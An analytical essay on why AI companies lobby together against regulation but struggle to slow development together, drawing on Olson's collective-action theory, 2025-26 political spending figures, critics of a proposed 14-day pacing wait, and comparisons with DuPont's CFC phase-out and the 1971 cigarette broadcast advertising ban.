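Suppose a new rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each but would be worth $100 to each of 250 million people. The public would gain $25 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the country would be better off overall. Now suppose a $100 million campaign against the rule would lower its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The campaign is worth $200 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for all of it. A $100 million campaign that raised the rule's chance by the same amount would be worth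 only $10 to each member of the public. None of them would fund it alone, and most would not even give $10, because one small gift makes no difference and they would benefit from the rule whether or not they gave.

Olson thought small groups cooperate better on some goals than on others. When companies lobby for a tax cut, they all benefit, and each welcomes others to share the bill. When they agree to limit sales, a company that stays out can take the others' customers. Likewise, AI developers can all benefit from defeating a law, but one that slows down can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Olson's argument suggests that developers will find it easier to lobby together than to slow down together.

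### What AI companies spent on politics

Much of AI companies' political spending in 2025 and early 2026 fits Olson's argument. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules instead of separate state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. A few donors supplied most of it, above all the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta planned to spend about $65 million through its own political groups, mostly on state elections. Meta also spent more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

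These companies and investors could easily afford more. The four largest builders of data centers were spending about $80 million an hour in 2026, so the $190 million from Leading the Future and Meta would pay for less than two and a half hours of construction.

But AI companies did not all want the same thing. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That is less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and little more than a tenth of the $190 million on the other side. Public First Action hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in all.

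Olson's argument explains why Anthropic can afford to organize, but not which side it takes. Anthropic may want regulation because its leaders think AI is dangerous, which would explain its donation. A commercial motive would also explain it, since a law that made competitors follow the safety practices Anthropic already pays for would remove a disadvantage.

The industry has also lost to a much larger group. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. Many AI companies and investors wanted federal limits on state laws. State officials, child safety groups and musicians were among those who fought the provision. Their success fits Olson's observation that large groups often lobby through organizations that already exist for another purpose. A state attorney general, for example, can oppose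 a bill without first raising money from voters.

The campaign against state laws continued after that defeat. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. Money may also keep politicians quiet. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that Democrats "absolutely cannot let the AI money silence us".

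Money from the AI industry can delay and weaken regulation, but it has not prevented it. The companies are also less united than the five in the example, because Anthropic is funding the side that supports regulation.

### Critics of pacing

Some critics think pacing would protect the companies that are already ahead. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article written before Amodei's September essay, argues that Anthropic can afford to follow complicated rules but a start-up with ten employees can't. If following the rules cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, but the start-up would have to close.

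A law can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, for example, applies its strictest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The proposed waiting period would also hold back the leader most. A company six months behind could use its new models in research immediately, because they would not be far ahead of existing models.

Karpf makes a stronger version of the criticism. He believes Amodei's worries are sincere but thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. He would rather have regulators make companies pay for the harm they cause than let the industry design its own rules.

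Other critics want developers to stop now. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He writes that Anthropic's 14-day wait is like slowing to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would then add only 12 weeks.

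This criticism is right about the 14 days, which even Amodei calls a small step. Whether developers should stop altogether depends on how likely they are to make AI safe while they keep building it. Amodei thinks they can, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, and by the time he did change it, Anthropic might have much more to lose by stopping.

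A third group thinks slowing down would kill people. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but somebody stopped that AI from existing. His firm has invested heavily in AI, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, illustrates the harm delay can do with the death of his father from a disease that became curable a few years later.

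If more capable AI would save a million lives a year, a worldwide delay that postponed this benefit by six weeks would lead to about 115,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. The delay would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it took at least one in 71,000 off the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people. A delay that didn't improve safety would only lead to more deaths, so what developers do with the time matters as much as how long they wait.

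### DuPont and the ozone layer

Companies have sometimes accepted limits on a profitable product. DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont spent years disputing the need for strict limits, but in 1986 it began to support an international limit. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to cut their CFC use by half.

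DuPont still hesitated to give up CFCs completely. In early March 1988, its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported new evidence of ozone loss, the company promised to phase out the chemicals.

DuPont could afford this. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only around 2% of its revenue. It was also developing substitutes, which cost more to make. Few customers would pay extra for them while CFCs were still legal, so a general limit would create a market for the new chemicals. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, which made it harder for a producer to escape the limit by moving abroad.

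### Tobacco

In the 1950s, the big American cigarette companies sold almost nothing but cigarettes. After studies linked smoking to lung cancer, their executives met in New York in December 1953 and planned a joint response. The next month, they ran newspaper advertisements that questioned the evidence and promised to fund research. They also sold more filter cigarettes, which many smokers wrongly believed were safe. In 2006, a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

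Yet in 1969 the same companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Each company had been advertising partly to keep its customers from switching to another brand. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. The companies spent less on advertising that year and sold more cigarettes. They also no longer faced the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to run alongside their advertisements.

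| Product | Share of the seller's revenue | Substitute the seller could offer |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs (DuPont, 1980s) | About 2% | More expensive chemicals that did nearly the same job |
| Cigarettes (large US companies, 1950s) | Nearly all | None that was safe |
| AI models (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026) | Nearly all | Their existing models, for a while |

In the share of revenue at stake, OpenAI and Anthropic are much more like the cigarette companies than like DuPont, so they would probably fight a ban on AI just as hard. But a shared limit on the pace of development would let them keep selling their existing models. In that way it is closer to the advertising ban, which reduced what rivals spent on competing while letting them all keep selling. Developers could have a financial reason to welcome such a limit if it applied to everyone.

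The comparison with cigarette advertising and CFCs fails in other ways. Cigarette advertisements were mostly a waste to the public, whereas slower AI progress would deprive people of better products. Governments could count tons of CFCs, but they have no equally simple measure of how capable a model is. DuPont could replace CFCs with less damaging chemicals that still cooled refrigerators. AI developers have no such replacement for a more capable model, because the ability that customers pay for can be the same one that makes it dangerous. Some governments also expect AI to give them a military advantage, which none expected from CFCs.
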